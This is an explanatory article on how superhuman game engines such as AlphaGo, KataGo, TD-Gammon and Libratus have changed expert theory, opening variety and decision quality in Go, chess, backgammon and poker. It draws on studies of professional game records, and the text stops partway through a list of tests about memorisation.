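# How superhuman AI changes human expertise and understanding

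## What it means for a machine to exceed the experts

Computer programs have played chess, Go, backgammon and poker better than any person for years. People still play these games, and many serious players of chess and Go now study with the programs that beat them. This has let researchers study whether a stronger machine changes the accepted knowledge of a field, whether experts make better decisions on their own, whether they understand what the machine does, and which skills they lose. The same questions now apply to parts of mathematics and professional work, where AI systems have begun to match or exceed experts but there are far fewer years of evidence.

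People use "superhuman" loosely, but in a stricter sense a machine is superhuman at a task when it gets better results than the best human experts under equal conditions. It can meet that standard without performing perfectly, being good at anything else, or being able to explain any of its choices.

### The main programs and matches

Home chess computers went on sale in the late 1970s, and a good club player could beat them. In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro at IBM built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that learned by playing itself and came close to the best human players. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Computers took longer to beat the best Go players, partly because Go has more possible moves. ITPro's *A definitive preview of the AI era* gives figures of around 250 per turn in Go and about 35 in chess. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion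 Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015. In March 2016, according to Google DeepMind, it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1. AlphaZero, which learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, followed in December 2017. Free engines built on the same ideas include Leela Zero, from 2017, and KataGo, from 2019.

Free engines mattered more to ordinary players than AlphaGo's match in March 2016, because DeepMind never released AlphaGo. *The Game Is Not over Yet* (Egri-Nagy and Törmänen, 2020) describes how access spread in a university Go course. In early 2019, students watched an analysis that the instructor had prepared on one dedicated computer. A year later, an engine analyzed most of their games, and by late 2020 the game server gave them engine analysis immediately. Much of the effect of superhuman Go on human play should therefore appear some years after the match.

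### Better than whom, and how often

"The machine beats the experts" can mean that it beats an average expert, that it beats the best one, or that it makes the better choice in every case. Fan Hui was a professional and a champion, but he was not among the best players in the world, so his 5–0 loss showed only that AlphaGo could beat a typical expert. The match against Lee Sedol supported the claim that AlphaGo could beat the best, which is what "superhuman" requires. It also showed that AlphaGo did not make the better choice in every case, because AlphaGo misjudged a position in the fourth game and lost.

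Later engines are far stronger but still not always right. AlphaZero won 60 games and lost 40 against an earlier DeepMind program, AlphaGo Zero, and *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports weaknesses in KataGo. Being right every time would require perfect play, which nobody has come close to establishing in Go. Mathematicians have solved checkers from its starting position, meaning that they know the result of perfect play and a strategy that achieves it. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen note that mathematicians have solved Go only on boards of up to 30 intersections, while the standard board has 361. Their article adds that a perfect player would give every position a winning chance of 0%, 50% or 100%, since perfect play leads to a win, a draw or a loss. An engine's estimate of 63% for Black therefore partly reflects its uncertainty about the result of perfect play.

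When an expert and an engine disagree about a position, the engine's record over many games is a good reason to think the engine is probably right, but it doesn't prove that it is.

The "equal conditions" in the definition are imprecise. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, a leading chess engine, in which each program had one minute per move. But AlphaZero ran on four of Google's specialised chips, while Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with one gigabyte of memory for its table of stored positions, and whether those conditions are equal is a matter of judgement. Conditions are even harder to equate between a person and a machine. Both can have the same rules and the same clock, but a brain runs on about 20 watts, while Egri-Nagy and Törmänen estimate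 that a standard computer with a good graphics card uses 200 or more. They add that a Raspberry Pi 4, a tiny computer that draws under 10 watts, can also play Go at superhuman strength, though that figure excludes the energy used in training.

### Measuring the gap

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating, a system that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised. Two players' ratings, $R_A$ and $R_B$, predict the expected score of player A:

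$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The expected score is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of one half. If A is rated 800 points below B, the exponent is 800/400 = 2, and A's expected score is 1/(1 + 100) = 1/101, or about 1%. Over 101 games, that could mean one win and 100 losses, or two draws and 99 losses.

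The official table in the rating regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, gives the weaker player a slightly lower expected score than the formula does when the rating gap is large, and rounds that score to zero once the gap passes 735 points. The table follows the bell curve that Elo first assumed, whereas the formula follows a logistic curve. The two nearly agree for ordinary gaps.

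Elo also helps in interpreting reports of machine victories. AlphaZero won 28 of its 100 games against Stockfish, drew 72 and lost none. Its score of 64% corresponds to a lead of only about 100 Elo points. Silver and colleagues rightly call the result convincing, but they note that frequent draws compress the Elo scale in top-level chess, so a small rating difference can accompany a large difference in how many games each side wins.

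A rating has meaning only within the pool of players who produced it, and people and engines play in separate pools. Magnus Carlsen led the human list in May 2026 with 2840, according to *Sindarov Rises To No. 5, Erdogmus Becomes Youngest-Ever 2700* (2026). A Swedish list that ranked chess programs until the end of 2023 had its last leader at 3586. Subtracting one rating from the other doesn't reliably predict how Carlsen would do against that program (the result would be a score a little over 1%), because the engines earned their ratings almost entirely against other engines. The Swedish testers had tied their scale to games against people in 2000, when the top program was rated near 2600, and the programs gained almost a thousand points after that. Engine ratings also vary with the playing conditions. One recent version of Stockfish is rated almost 3800 on a list of very fast games and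 about 3600 on a list of slower ones. The best engine is undoubtedly stronger than the best person, but nobody knows by how many Elo points. Go allows a more direct measure because the weaker side can start with extra stones on the board, and Shin Jin-seo's 2026 handicap match against KataGo used this method.

### How a modern engine works

A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions and chooses moves. Until 2017, the strongest engines relied on human knowledge that programmers had written down. According to Silver and colleagues, the 2016 version of Stockfish scored a position by adding up handcrafted features such as material, pawn structure and king safety, each with its own weight. Players could look up these weights to see how much each feature counted. Stockfish searched about 70 million positions per second, discarding any line provably worse than one it had already found.

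AlphaGo and its successors use neural networks instead. A neural network is a large mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which training tunes. AlphaGo had two, a policy network that proposed moves and a value network that predicted the winner. AlphaZero combined them into a single network with two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $s$ is the position, $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\mathbf{p}$ lists a probability for each possible move, and $v$ is the expected result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, $v$ becomes an expected score in Elo's sense. Because draws hardly occur in Go, this score is the estimated probability of winning there, which players call the win rate.

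The network's first guess is already strong, and a search improves it. The engine explores possible continuations in a series of steps, or playouts, each of which follows one line of moves a little further than before. At every branch it must decide which move to explore next. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, gives the rule. The engine picks the move $m$ with the highest value of

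$$V_m + 1.1\,P_m\,\frac{\sqrt{n}}{1 + n_m}$$

Here $n$ is the number of playouts so far across all moves, and $n_m$ is the number that went through move $m$. The network gave that move probability $P_m$, and $V_m$ is the average value of the positions reached through it.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and that after 100 playouts they have received 60, 30 and 10, with average values of 0.55, 0.52 and 0.60. The rule then scores the moves at about 0.68, 0.59 and 0.70, so the next playout goes to the third move, even though the network gave it the lowest probability. If that move keeps doing well, its share of the playouts will grow. The engine normally plays the move with the most playouts, so it can end up choosing a move that the network initially ranked last.

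Training comes from self-play, in which the program learns from games against itself. AlphaZero began with random weights, so its first games were nonsense. It chose moves for both sides by search, and when a game ended the rules fixed the result $z$ as −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusted the weights to reduce this quantity:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

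The first term is large when the network forecast the result badly. The second is large when its move probabilities differ from $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, the probabilities the search produced, and the last keeps the weights from growing too big. Because the search looks ahead, its choice tends to be better than the network's first guess. The network gradually learns to guess immediately what had taken hundreds of playouts to find, and the next search starts from that better guess.

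AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 chips generating games. KataGo made the method work with far less hardware. Wu reports that its main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and used about 4.2 million games, none played by humans.

The network improves by matching results and search counts, which does not require anything a person would recognise as an explanation. Its output is a move and a number. KataGo adds an estimate of the final score, and most engines can display the moves they predict will follow, but these additions are still only moves and numbers. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen find such output most useful when the player could have had the idea unaided and missed only a key later move. More often, they say, the engine's choice depends on an evaluation of the whole board that is hard to put in human terms.

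Researchers often measure the quality of a move by the engine's estimated win rate. If the best move keeps a player's win rate at 62% and the move played leaves it at 55%, the move played was seven percentage points worse. But the network learned to estimate win rates from games between copies of itself. A win rate of 90% is therefore a forecast of what happens when an engine plays on for both sides, and a person in the same position may well lose.

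### Performance, theory and understanding

Human expertise also has three parts, and a machine can change one without changing the others. Performance is how well someone does the task. Theory is a field's shared, recorded knowledge, such as the opening sequences that chess players regard as sound. Understanding is grasping why a choice is good, well enough to predict it, explain it and extend the reasoning to new cases.

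Theory, performance and understanding can change separately. Suppose chess books have always recommended a certain tenth move for White in one opening, until an engine finds a better move and the next edition recommends that instead. Theory has changed, but a player who hasn't read the new edition plays exactly as before, and perhaps nobody can yet say what was wrong with the old move. When she reads it and memorises the new move, she starts to score better with the opening, though theory hasn't changed since the new edition and she understands no more than she did. She may not know how to continue if her opponent plays a reply that isn't in the book. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen warn Go players that a single deviation can leave someone who has memorised a sequence unsure what to do next. A year later, she works out that the old move left her bishop without a good square, and she can now say in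 which other openings the same move will fail. Her understanding has grown, though the book's recommendation and her own tenth move are the same as before.

Game records show performance and, over many players, theory, but they are poor evidence of understanding, because a memorised move looks the same as an understood one. To tell them apart, someone has to put the player in a position she hasn't seen or ask her to explain the move.

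### Learning from a machine and working with one

A person can use the same engine in two ways. In instructional use, someone learns with the machine and then performs without it, as when a Go player reviews yesterday's game with KataGo, finds their worst moves, and plays the next tournament unaided. In Google's *8 years later* (2024), Lee Sedol says Go is taught very differently than it was before AlphaGo. In assistive use, the person uses the machine during the task itself, as when a programmer accepts code from an AI system while writing.

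Better results with a machine's help don't always mean that a person has become more skilled. A chess player who studies with an engine for months and then does better in tournaments, where she plays without it, has improved. When a programmer produces better code while using an AI system, the result reflects both of them. His own skill may have risen, fallen or stayed the same, and finding out would require testing him without the system.

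Competitive games normally keep the two uses apart by rule, since consulting an engine during a game is cheating. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen call cheating rampant in online Go, so online records are weaker evidence of unaided skill than supervised games. One way to detect cheating is to look for play that is too consistently good. Most workplaces have no rule against consulting the machine, and people usually keep it on while they work.

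## How the theory of a field changes

Much of the recorded theory of a game consists of judgements about which early moves are sound and which a good player needn't consider. Strong programs led experts to reverse some of these judgements in Go, backgammon and poker, while chess openings changed much less.

### The corner invasion in Go

Go players take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. They usually start in the corners, where the edges of the board help enclose territory. A common first move is the 4-4 point, on the fourth line from each edge. This leaves room for the opponent to invade at the 3-3 point, one diagonal step closer to the corner.

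Suppose White has the stone on the 4-4 point and Black invades. White blocks on one side, Black extends along the edge on the other, and White adds a stone outside to contain Black. Black gets the corner, and White gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. The wall helps White in later fights and in enclosing territory elsewhere, an effect Go players call influence. The textbook sequence then continued with more exchanges (each a move and its reply), which made Black's corner safer and White's wall stronger. According to DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo*, players had long considered this sequence unsuitable for the opening because it gave White too much influence.

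AlphaGo invaded early and left those last exchanges out. This made its corner slightly less secure, but it could still protect the stones there by escaping along the side or by finishing the textbook sequence later. If White used a move to prevent one, Black could choose the other. Black had therefore taken territory and given White only a moderate wall. At least one professional had tried the idea in an official game by the time DeepMind described it, shortly before a 2017 summit in Wuzhen. Players may well have been right about the full sequence, but they were wrong to reject the early invasion along with it.

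AlphaGo also contradicted a proverb that stones on the fourth line gain influence, stones on the third gain territory and stones on the second lead only to defeat. In one game it played six stones along the second line for only four points of territory, because they kept White's stones apart, and it later wore down the influence White had gained. In a corner opening called the Magic Sword, it let the opponent build a powerful wall and then attacked it. Kim Jiseok, a leading Korean professional, won a tournament game with this variation. In other games, though, AlphaGo gave up three corners for influence, so players couldn't replace the proverb with a rule that territory is worth more than influence. DeepMind concludes that the value of influence depends entirely on context.

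DeepMind was describing its own program, but game records confirm that professionals changed their corner play. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compared professional games from before and after February 2017, when the public first got access to a strong engine, Leela. It defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner and found 80,952 different patterns in 52,507 games. The five most popular patterns from before 2017 quickly fell out of use. The most popular pattern afterwards soon rose from a share of almost 0% to 18.7%.

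The new patterns also keep the win rate steadier from move to move, which Choi and colleagues treat as evidence of a better balance between the players. However, an engine produced those win rates, so the result shows that professionals adopted patterns that engines rate highly. Whether the patterns are better depends on the engines' playing strength.

### Opening rolls in backgammon

A backgammon player rolls dice to move fifteen checkers around a track of 24 points and then off the board. Each player numbers the points from their own end, so a checker on point 24 has the whole track ahead of it. An opponent who lands on a lone checker sends it back to the start. Two checkers on the same point are safe and block the opponent.

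Suppose a player opens the game with a 2 and a 1. Both popular plays use the 2 to bring a checker from point 13 to point 11, and they differ in how they use the 1:

- Slotting moves a checker from point 6 to point 5, where it stands alone. If the opponent misses it, the player can often add a second checker next turn and own a valuable block. But 15 of the opponent's 36 possible rolls hit it, and it then loses 20 points of progress.
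- Splitting moves one of the two rearmost checkers from point 24 to point 23. A hit there costs little because the checker has barely started, and the pair now has more ways to escape or to form a safe point in enemy territory.

By the end of the 1970s, according to the article series *Mastering Backgammon*, a player could go through a tournament without seeing anyone split their back checkers with an opening 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1. The top players of the time favoured complex positions and had displaced an older generation that preferred to race home. In the 1990s, the neural-network programs TD-Gammon and Jellyfish split with these rolls, and many players immediately started doing the same.

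Some top players had good reason to hesitate before accepting the programs' low rating of slotting. Slotting leads more often to back games, in which a player who has fallen far behind holds points in the opponent's home area and waits for a late hit. The programs played back games terribly, so they might have underrated slotting.

Players tested the two plays with rollouts, in which a program plays a position to the end many times with different dice rolls and averages the results. Woolsey (1995) wrote in *Opening Rolls* that rollouts by three programs had given experts new insights into the openings. Rollouts don't fully answer the sceptics, since a program that plays back games badly also plays them badly in a rollout. Even so, *Mastering Backgammon* reports that almost everyone was soon splitting.

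TD-Gammon influenced backgammon theory before it was superhuman. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that successive versions lost to top players by 13 points over 51 games, by 7 over 38 and by 1 over 40. A program can be slightly weaker than the best players overall and still evaluate some positions better than they do. Bill Robertie, a former world champion who played against it, thought it had improved on the usual expert play in at least a few cases. Experts also revised their theory without the program's help. Tesauro writes that over the previous 20 years they had come to reject many beliefs they had once held almost unanimously.

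Later programs reversed part of the new theory. The Gammon Press notes that Extreme Gammon, a stronger program from 2010, ranks slotting first with a 2-1, and that rollouts support this play. In a survey in *Backgammon Openings*, 60.1% of players split with this roll and 35.6% slotted. Players who had switched to splitting in the 1990s because a computer "must be right" had probably given up the better play for this roll.

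### Overbets in poker

Poker players usually size their bets in relation to the pot, the money already at stake. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an interview in which the researcher Noam Brown says that people facing a $100 pot would bet between $25 and $100, or $150 if they felt adventurous. His team's program Libratus, which beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em in 2017, sometimes bet around $10,000. An expert with the second-best possible hand might then spend five minutes deciding whether to call.

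Experts had associated such overbets with bad players, who bet everything for no reason. Brown says that the bets work if the player makes them in the right situations and with the right balance of hands. A simplified final round shows what balance means. Let the pot be $P$ and the bet $B$, and suppose the bettor has either an unbeatable hand or nothing. The opponent risks $B$ to win $P + B$, so calling breaks even when the share of bluffs among these bets is

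$$\frac{B}{P + 2B}$$

If a player bets $10,000 into a $100 pot only with unbeatable hands, opponents will fold. A player who makes that bet mostly as a bluff will lose money to anyone who calls. With the right mixture, the opponent does equally well by calling or folding. Bluffs make up almost 50% of that mixture, compared with 25% for a $50 bet into the same pot.

Professionals left the 2017 match saying they would overbet more, and Brown says overbets have since become much more popular in high-stakes games. He also says all professionals now train with bots. This is the program creator's own account, with no count of hands to support it, but the change he describes is specific and other players could check it.

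Experts don't always adopt a machine's strategy, even when they believe it works. Markus Zijlstra, an expert at the board game Diplomacy, told Dharna and colleagues what he had learned from Diplodocus, a program for a version of the game in which players can't talk. He now retreats to easily defended regions when attacked, as the program did. But he won't play its full opening for Germany, which stakes everything on one alliance. He suspects it would improve his average result, but he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in.

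### Chess after AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, yet it mostly confirmed the openings people already played. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) cites research showing that AlphaZero came to play many of the same first moves as people, in roughly the same proportions. Beheim adds that chess openings seem to have changed in small steps since engines became superhuman.

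Chess players already knew the plan of advancing the pawn at the edge of the board towards the opposing king, but they say AlphaZero's games made them more willing to try it early. This is the change they most often credit to AlphaZero. A pawn that gets far enough takes away squares the king might need, and it can remain a danger into the endgame. Players had been studying with strong engines for about two decades when AlphaZero appeared, so earlier programs had probably corrected many of the mistakes in opening theory.

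### Whether theory grew more varied

A new opening gives experts another choice, but if they all adopt it and drop the old ones, the range of play narrows. Beheim examined this using 118,348 Go games between people from 1600 to 2024. He looked mainly at the first two moves, Black's opening stone and White's reply. After allowing for the symmetry of the board, there are 16,902 possible pairs, but players used only 256 of them, and eight accounted for 90% of the games.

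Beheim measured variety with Shannon diversity:

$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of games that begin with opening $i$, and $D$ is the effective number of openings. $D$ is 2 if players use two openings equally often, but only about 1.4 if they use one in 90% of games and the other in 10%, because the rarer one adds little variety. For the whole database, $D$ is 11.1.

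To measure change, he compared each period's distribution of openings, $P$, with the previous period's, $Q$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \Vert Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \Vert M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \Vert M)$$

$M$ is the average of the two distributions, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \Vert M) = \sum_i p_i \log(p_i/m_i)$ measures how far $P$ lies from that average. The divergence is zero when nothing has changed. The preferences in a field can reverse without making it more or less varied. If the 90% opening in the last example falls to 10% and the other rises to 90%, diversity stays at 1.4, but the divergence is 0.37, more than half of its maximum of 0.69.

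Go openings were most varied in the early 1930s, when young professionals in Japan abandoned centuries-old openings for radical experiments. Most of these experiments died out after the Second World War. Diversity rose in the 1970s, then declined to its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It increased moderately when superhuman engines arrived. Divergence spiked in 2018 and then returned to its level before AlphaGo, and the third to fifth moves followed the same pattern. No new family of openings appeared. Beheim calls the change incremental, which is accurate when it is compared with the change in the 1930s.

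Choi and colleagues found a much larger change in the corners. The four most common patterns had made up 8–13% of corner play for about 15 years, and their share rose to 37% after engines became available. A second measure, the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, is the sum of the squared shares of all patterns, and it rose from about 0.005 to 0.05. One divided by this index gives the effective number of equally popular patterns, which fell from about 200 to 20. Convergence was strongest among the best players. In 2021, the ten most common patterns accounted for 66.8% of corner play in the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% in the bottom tenth.

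The two studies differ partly because they look at different moves. A 3-3 invasion normally comes after the first two moves, so players can keep placing their first stones where they did in 2015 and still replace most of what they play in the corners. Beheim also compared openings to a depth of 50 moves, but that comparison sorts games largely by their first three moves, so it may miss a change in corner patterns. When he followed the moves themselves to a depth of seven, he found that the continuations of one major opening multiplied in the internet years and then narrowed once superhuman engines arrived, which agrees with Choi and colleagues.

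The same machine could produce novelty first and convergence later. Minkyu Shin and colleagues found a spike in new opening variations after AlphaGo. Novelty compares a move with everything players did before, while variety compares the players of one period with each other. Imagine that players use ten patterns equally often, so the effective number of patterns, calculated as one over the sum of the squared shares, is 10. Engines suggest four new patterns, and each soon takes 5% of games while the old ones fall to 8% each. The effective number rises to about 13.5. Players then settle on the best of the four, which reaches 60%, while the other three disappear and the ten old patterns keep 4% each. The effective number drops to about 2.7. The dominant pattern is also no longer novel, since it has appeared in thousands of recorded games.

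This also affects how to read the drop in divergence after 2018. Low divergence means only that one year's openings resemble the previous year's. Players may have settled on new habits rather than returned to what they did in 2015.

People's moves have also become more like the engines'. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes research that used a program similar to AlphaGo Zero to replay 300 years of human Go games. The players' moves matched the program's choices increasingly often over the centuries, with a steep rise from 2017. This suggests that people had been finding some of the same moves by themselves before 2017, and then began copying the engines.

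How much AI contributed to the narrowing depends on the moves. Much of the narrowing in the first two moves happened before AI. Beheim finds that variety was highest when Go players formed many small communities and fell as the internet joined them into a few large ones. In the corners, the shares were stable until 2017 and changed abruptly afterwards. Engines are the likely cause, although Choi and colleagues had no comparison group of professionals without access to them.

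Narrower play can be an improvement, since players who find a better move should use it. But it can also lead everybody to share the engine's mistakes. In backgammon, people who continued to slot with a 2-1 preserved a play that later programs favored.

### Tension across the whole board

Opening statistics can't show whether players also changed how they play the rest of the game. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, tried to measure this with a quantity they call strategic tension. It is high when many parts of the board are unsettled and depend on each other, so that one move can affect several fights.

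They treat each position as a network. Its nodes are groups of connected stones and contested zones, the empty areas that either player might still win. To find the zones, they use KataGo's estimate of who will own each intersection at the end, from −1 for White to +1 for Black. The link between two nodes $i$ and $j$ has the weight

$$w_{ij} = e^{-d_{ij}/L_0}\,\Big|\overline{\Delta_i \Delta_j}\Big|\,\frac{\sqrt{E_i E_j}}{19}$$

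The first factor weakens the link as the distance $d_{ij}$ grows, and $L_0$ shrinks as the board fills up, so late in the game only close neighbours affect each other much. For the second factor, the researchers add a stone at a random empty point and use KataGo to estimate the shifts in expected ownership around each node, $\Delta_i$ and $\Delta_j$. The average product of these shifts is large if both nodes tend to shift together, or consistently in opposite directions. The $E$ terms give more weight to groups that are close to capture, and to large zones next to groups with plenty of open space. The 19 is the width of the board.

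The weights form a matrix $W$, and tension is its leading eigenvalue $\lambda_1$, the largest number for which $W\mathbf{x} = \lambda_1 \mathbf{x}$ has a solution $\mathbf{x}$ other than zero. If a disturbance spreads from node to node and is multiplied by the weight of each link it crosses, then after many steps its total size changes by a factor of $\lambda_1$ per step. When four groups form two separate pairs, with a link of weight 1 inside each pair, tension is 1, the same as for a single pair, because the two fights are separate. If all four groups have links of weight 1 to each other, the fights depend on each other and tension rises to 3.

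Cerioli and colleagues added up the average tension over the first 200 moves of top professional games and found that it rose between 1980 and 2026. They grouped the games into periods of about four years, and a straight line explains 64% of the variation among the period averages ($R^2 = 0.643$, $p = 0.002$). There are only a dozen of these averages, however, and individual games vary far more. Tension was roughly level until 2007, increased after 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a higher level than before the rise.

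The increase began about eight years before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, so AlphaGo can't have started it. Cerioli and colleagues point out that the first Go programs to use a modern kind of search, such as Crazy Stone, had appeared by 2008. But those programs were much weaker than professionals, and online play and large game databases were spreading in the same years, so the early part of the rise may have little to do with Go programs. The peak after 2016 fits the influence of engines better. General improvement is an unlikely explanation, because stronger players have lower tension than weaker players of the same period. Beginners have the highest tension because they crowd their stones into messy local fights.

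The measure also depends on KataGo, which supplies the ownership estimates. Cerioli and colleagues compared these with Leela Zero's estimates in 50 positions and found correlations mostly between 0.70 and 0.98, which makes an error peculiar to KataGo less likely. But both engines learned from self-play, and a professional might consider a position settled when the engines rate it as unsettled.

Professionals don't seem to be simply imitating where engines place their stones. In a set of games from computer tournaments, with engines of very different strengths, the programs played farther from the previous move than professionals do, closer to the edge, and less often in contact with enemy stones. Since 2016, professionals have moved slightly in the opposite direction on all three measures. Leela Zero, playing against itself, was already close to human habits, and the tension in its games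 was only slightly higher than in those of modern professionals. Cerioli and colleagues also simulated games that reproduced the tournament engines' placement habits without looking ahead, and these games had low tension. The tension in real engine games must therefore come from how the moves work together, which a player can't copy by choosing similar points on the board.

Professionals now leave more of the board unsettled, but they still find these positions harder than engines do. While the result was still open, professionals playing since 2016 lost more than three points on 4.4% of their moves, against 2.1% for the tournament engines. They made almost no such mistakes in the first 40 moves, where they can rely on preparation, but made them on about 5–10% of moves in the middle of the game. This comparison also relies on KataGo's evaluations, which may favour programs that work in a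 similar way.

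## Whether experts make better decisions on their own

Go professionals changed their openings once they had strong engines, but a new opening isn't necessarily a better one. A player can also copy a good opening and play the rest of the game no better than before. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) scored more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021 to see whether individual moves had improved. Nearly all of these moves should reflect the players' unaided skill, since the rules forbid consulting an engine during a game.

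### Seventy-one years of moves

KataGo was the judge. In each position it picked its own move, and the researchers compared the win rate after that move with the win rate after the move the professional played. Their decision quality index (DQI) is

$$\text{DQI} = 100 - (W_{\text{engine}} - W_{\text{human}})$$

where both win rates are percentages. One unit of the index is therefore one percentage point of win rate. A professional who finds KataGo's own choice scores 100, which happened in about 40% of cases. KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations for each decision. To limit the work to the part of the game where players seemed to learn most from AI, the researchers scored only the first 60 moves.

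They then estimated how much each year raised or lowered the scores, controlling for who was playing, because the arrival of some strong newcomers could otherwise look like an improvement in everybody. The yearly figures were nearly flat for 66 years and rose clearly after 2016–2017. A forum post by Knotwilg in *AI makes humans better* gives the numbers, taken from a newspaper, as between −0.2 and 0.2 up to 2015 and about 0.7 from 2018 to 2021. The one small exception to the flat period was in the first ten moves, where quality rose slightly in the 1980s and fell again. Shin and colleagues suggest that players may have found better openings at the time and dropped them because they didn't see their value.

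The yearly figures show that professionals' opening moves improved little during their careers until engines arrived, and then improved within a few years. The professionals of 2015 could still have been better than those of 1950 before engines had any effect. If each generation started out stronger than the last and then stayed at the same level throughout its career, the control for players would absorb the difference between generations, and the yearly figures would stay flat.

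### Novel moves caught up with ordinary ones

The researchers measured novelty in chess by finding each game's "novel move", the first move that made its sequence differ from every earlier game in the database. The novelty index is 60 minus the number of that move, so a game with its novel move at move 10 scores 50, and one with its novel move at move 20 scores 40. The index tends to fall over time because each year's games leave fewer new sequences for later players, but it rose sharply after superhuman engines arrived.

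To connect novelty with quality, Shin and colleagues fitted a regression:

$$\text{DQI} = \beta_1 A + \beta_2 N + \beta_3 (A \times N) + \text{controls}$$

$A$ is 1 for moves played after the arrival of superhuman AI and 0 for earlier ones. $N$ is 1 for a novel move and 0 for any other. The controls are the player and the number of the move, since some stages of the game are harder than others. The estimates were $\beta_1 = 0.598$, $\beta_2 = -0.608$ and $\beta_3 = 0.515$. Adding up the terms that apply to each kind of move gives its average score relative to ordinary moves before AI:

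| | Before superhuman AI | After superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary moves | 0 | +0.598 |
| Novel moves | −0.608 | +0.505 |

Before AI, novel moves, which departed from known sequences, were usually worse than ordinary moves, by about 0.6 percentage points of win rate. Novel moves then improved by 1.11 points and ordinary moves by 0.60, which left novel moves only 0.09 points worse on average. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* said that novel moves had come to contribute more to decision quality than known ones, but they had only improved by more.

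The study's title credits the improvement to novelty, but the regression only weakly supports that. The study counts one novel move per game, or about one in 60 of the moves scored, so the extra improvement of 0.515 in novel moves adds less than 0.01 to the average over all moves. Almost all of the rise came from other moves, including every move after the novel one, when the position on the board is also new. Departing early from known play could still have helped by leading to positions that players handled better, but the regression doesn't test this. Shin and colleagues leave open whether AI raised quality by raising novelty.

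Novelty can also rise without anybody becoming more inventive. If professionals all switch to new corner patterns in the same few years, their games will differ from past records at an earlier move, even if each player is following a fashion. Players in the discussion that Knotwilg started offered another explanation, that someone who can check an idea with an engine in practice risks less by trying it in a serious game.

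### The size of the improvement

An improvement of 0.6 percentage points per move adds up over a game. Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so a player who had improved this much, against an opponent who hadn't, would be about 18 percentage points (30 × 0.6) better off after 60 moves. KataGo would rate that player's position at, say, 68% instead of 50%. In real games both players have usually improved, so neither gains an advantage.

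The 18 percentage points can also be converted into territory. White moves second in Go and receives compensation, called komi, which is usually 6.5 or 7.5 points. In *Can superhuman AI help us improve?*, a competitive player who writes as tuesdaybornwhale reports that an engine on a home computer gives White a 44% chance of winning from an empty board with a komi of 6.5, and 60% with 7.5. One point of territory is therefore worth about 16 percentage points at the start of an even game, so a professional's improvement over the whole opening is worth a little more than one point of territory. This can decide a close game, though tuesdaybornwhale considers the effect of AI on human play minimal.

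### Whether AI caused it

Professionals all gained access to the engines at about the same time, so the study of 5.8 million moves has no comparison group. Something else that changed in 2017 might have caused the improvement, although the sudden rise after a long flat stretch makes a coincidence less likely. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) also found significant improvement across 749,190 professional moves, strongest early in the game. But it covers the same period, so it can't rule out those other causes either.

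An earlier study, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), did have a comparison group, made up of professionals doing the 18 to 24 months of military service required of South Korean men. These players mostly live on a base, get a short leave every other month and play in at most one tournament a month. They have neither the time nor the hardware to study with an engine. The researchers scored about 1.36 million moves by Korean professionals from January 2014 to March 2020, this time with Leela Zero. On average, a professional's move was 3.52 percentage points worse than the engine's choice.

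Professionals outside the army began to close this gap after October 2017, when Leela Zero became available to everyone. They had improved very little in the 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The figures for professionals in the army stayed roughly level throughout, changing significantly only in April 2018.

Besides lacking engines, soldiers practise less and see fewer other players. But this was equally true before 2017, so it can't easily explain why the two groups diverged only after the engines came out. A more serious problem is that soldiers played few games, so their monthly figures are imprecise and a moderate improvement could have gone undetected. Soldiers also missed the chance to learn new moves from colleagues who had studied with engines, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a player's own study from the effect of learning from other professionals. Both effects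 would come from AI, and together with the timing this makes AI the most likely cause of the improvement.

### Better judgement or better memory

A player can score higher by memorising engine moves without being able to extend them to new positions. Shin and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

- They removed every move that matched KataGo's choice. If players had only memorised the engine's best moves, the remaining 60% should not have improved. They did, by a similar amount.
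- They divided the games into blocks of ten moves. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before, so a memorised sequence should no longer help. Quality still rose in moves 21 to 50.
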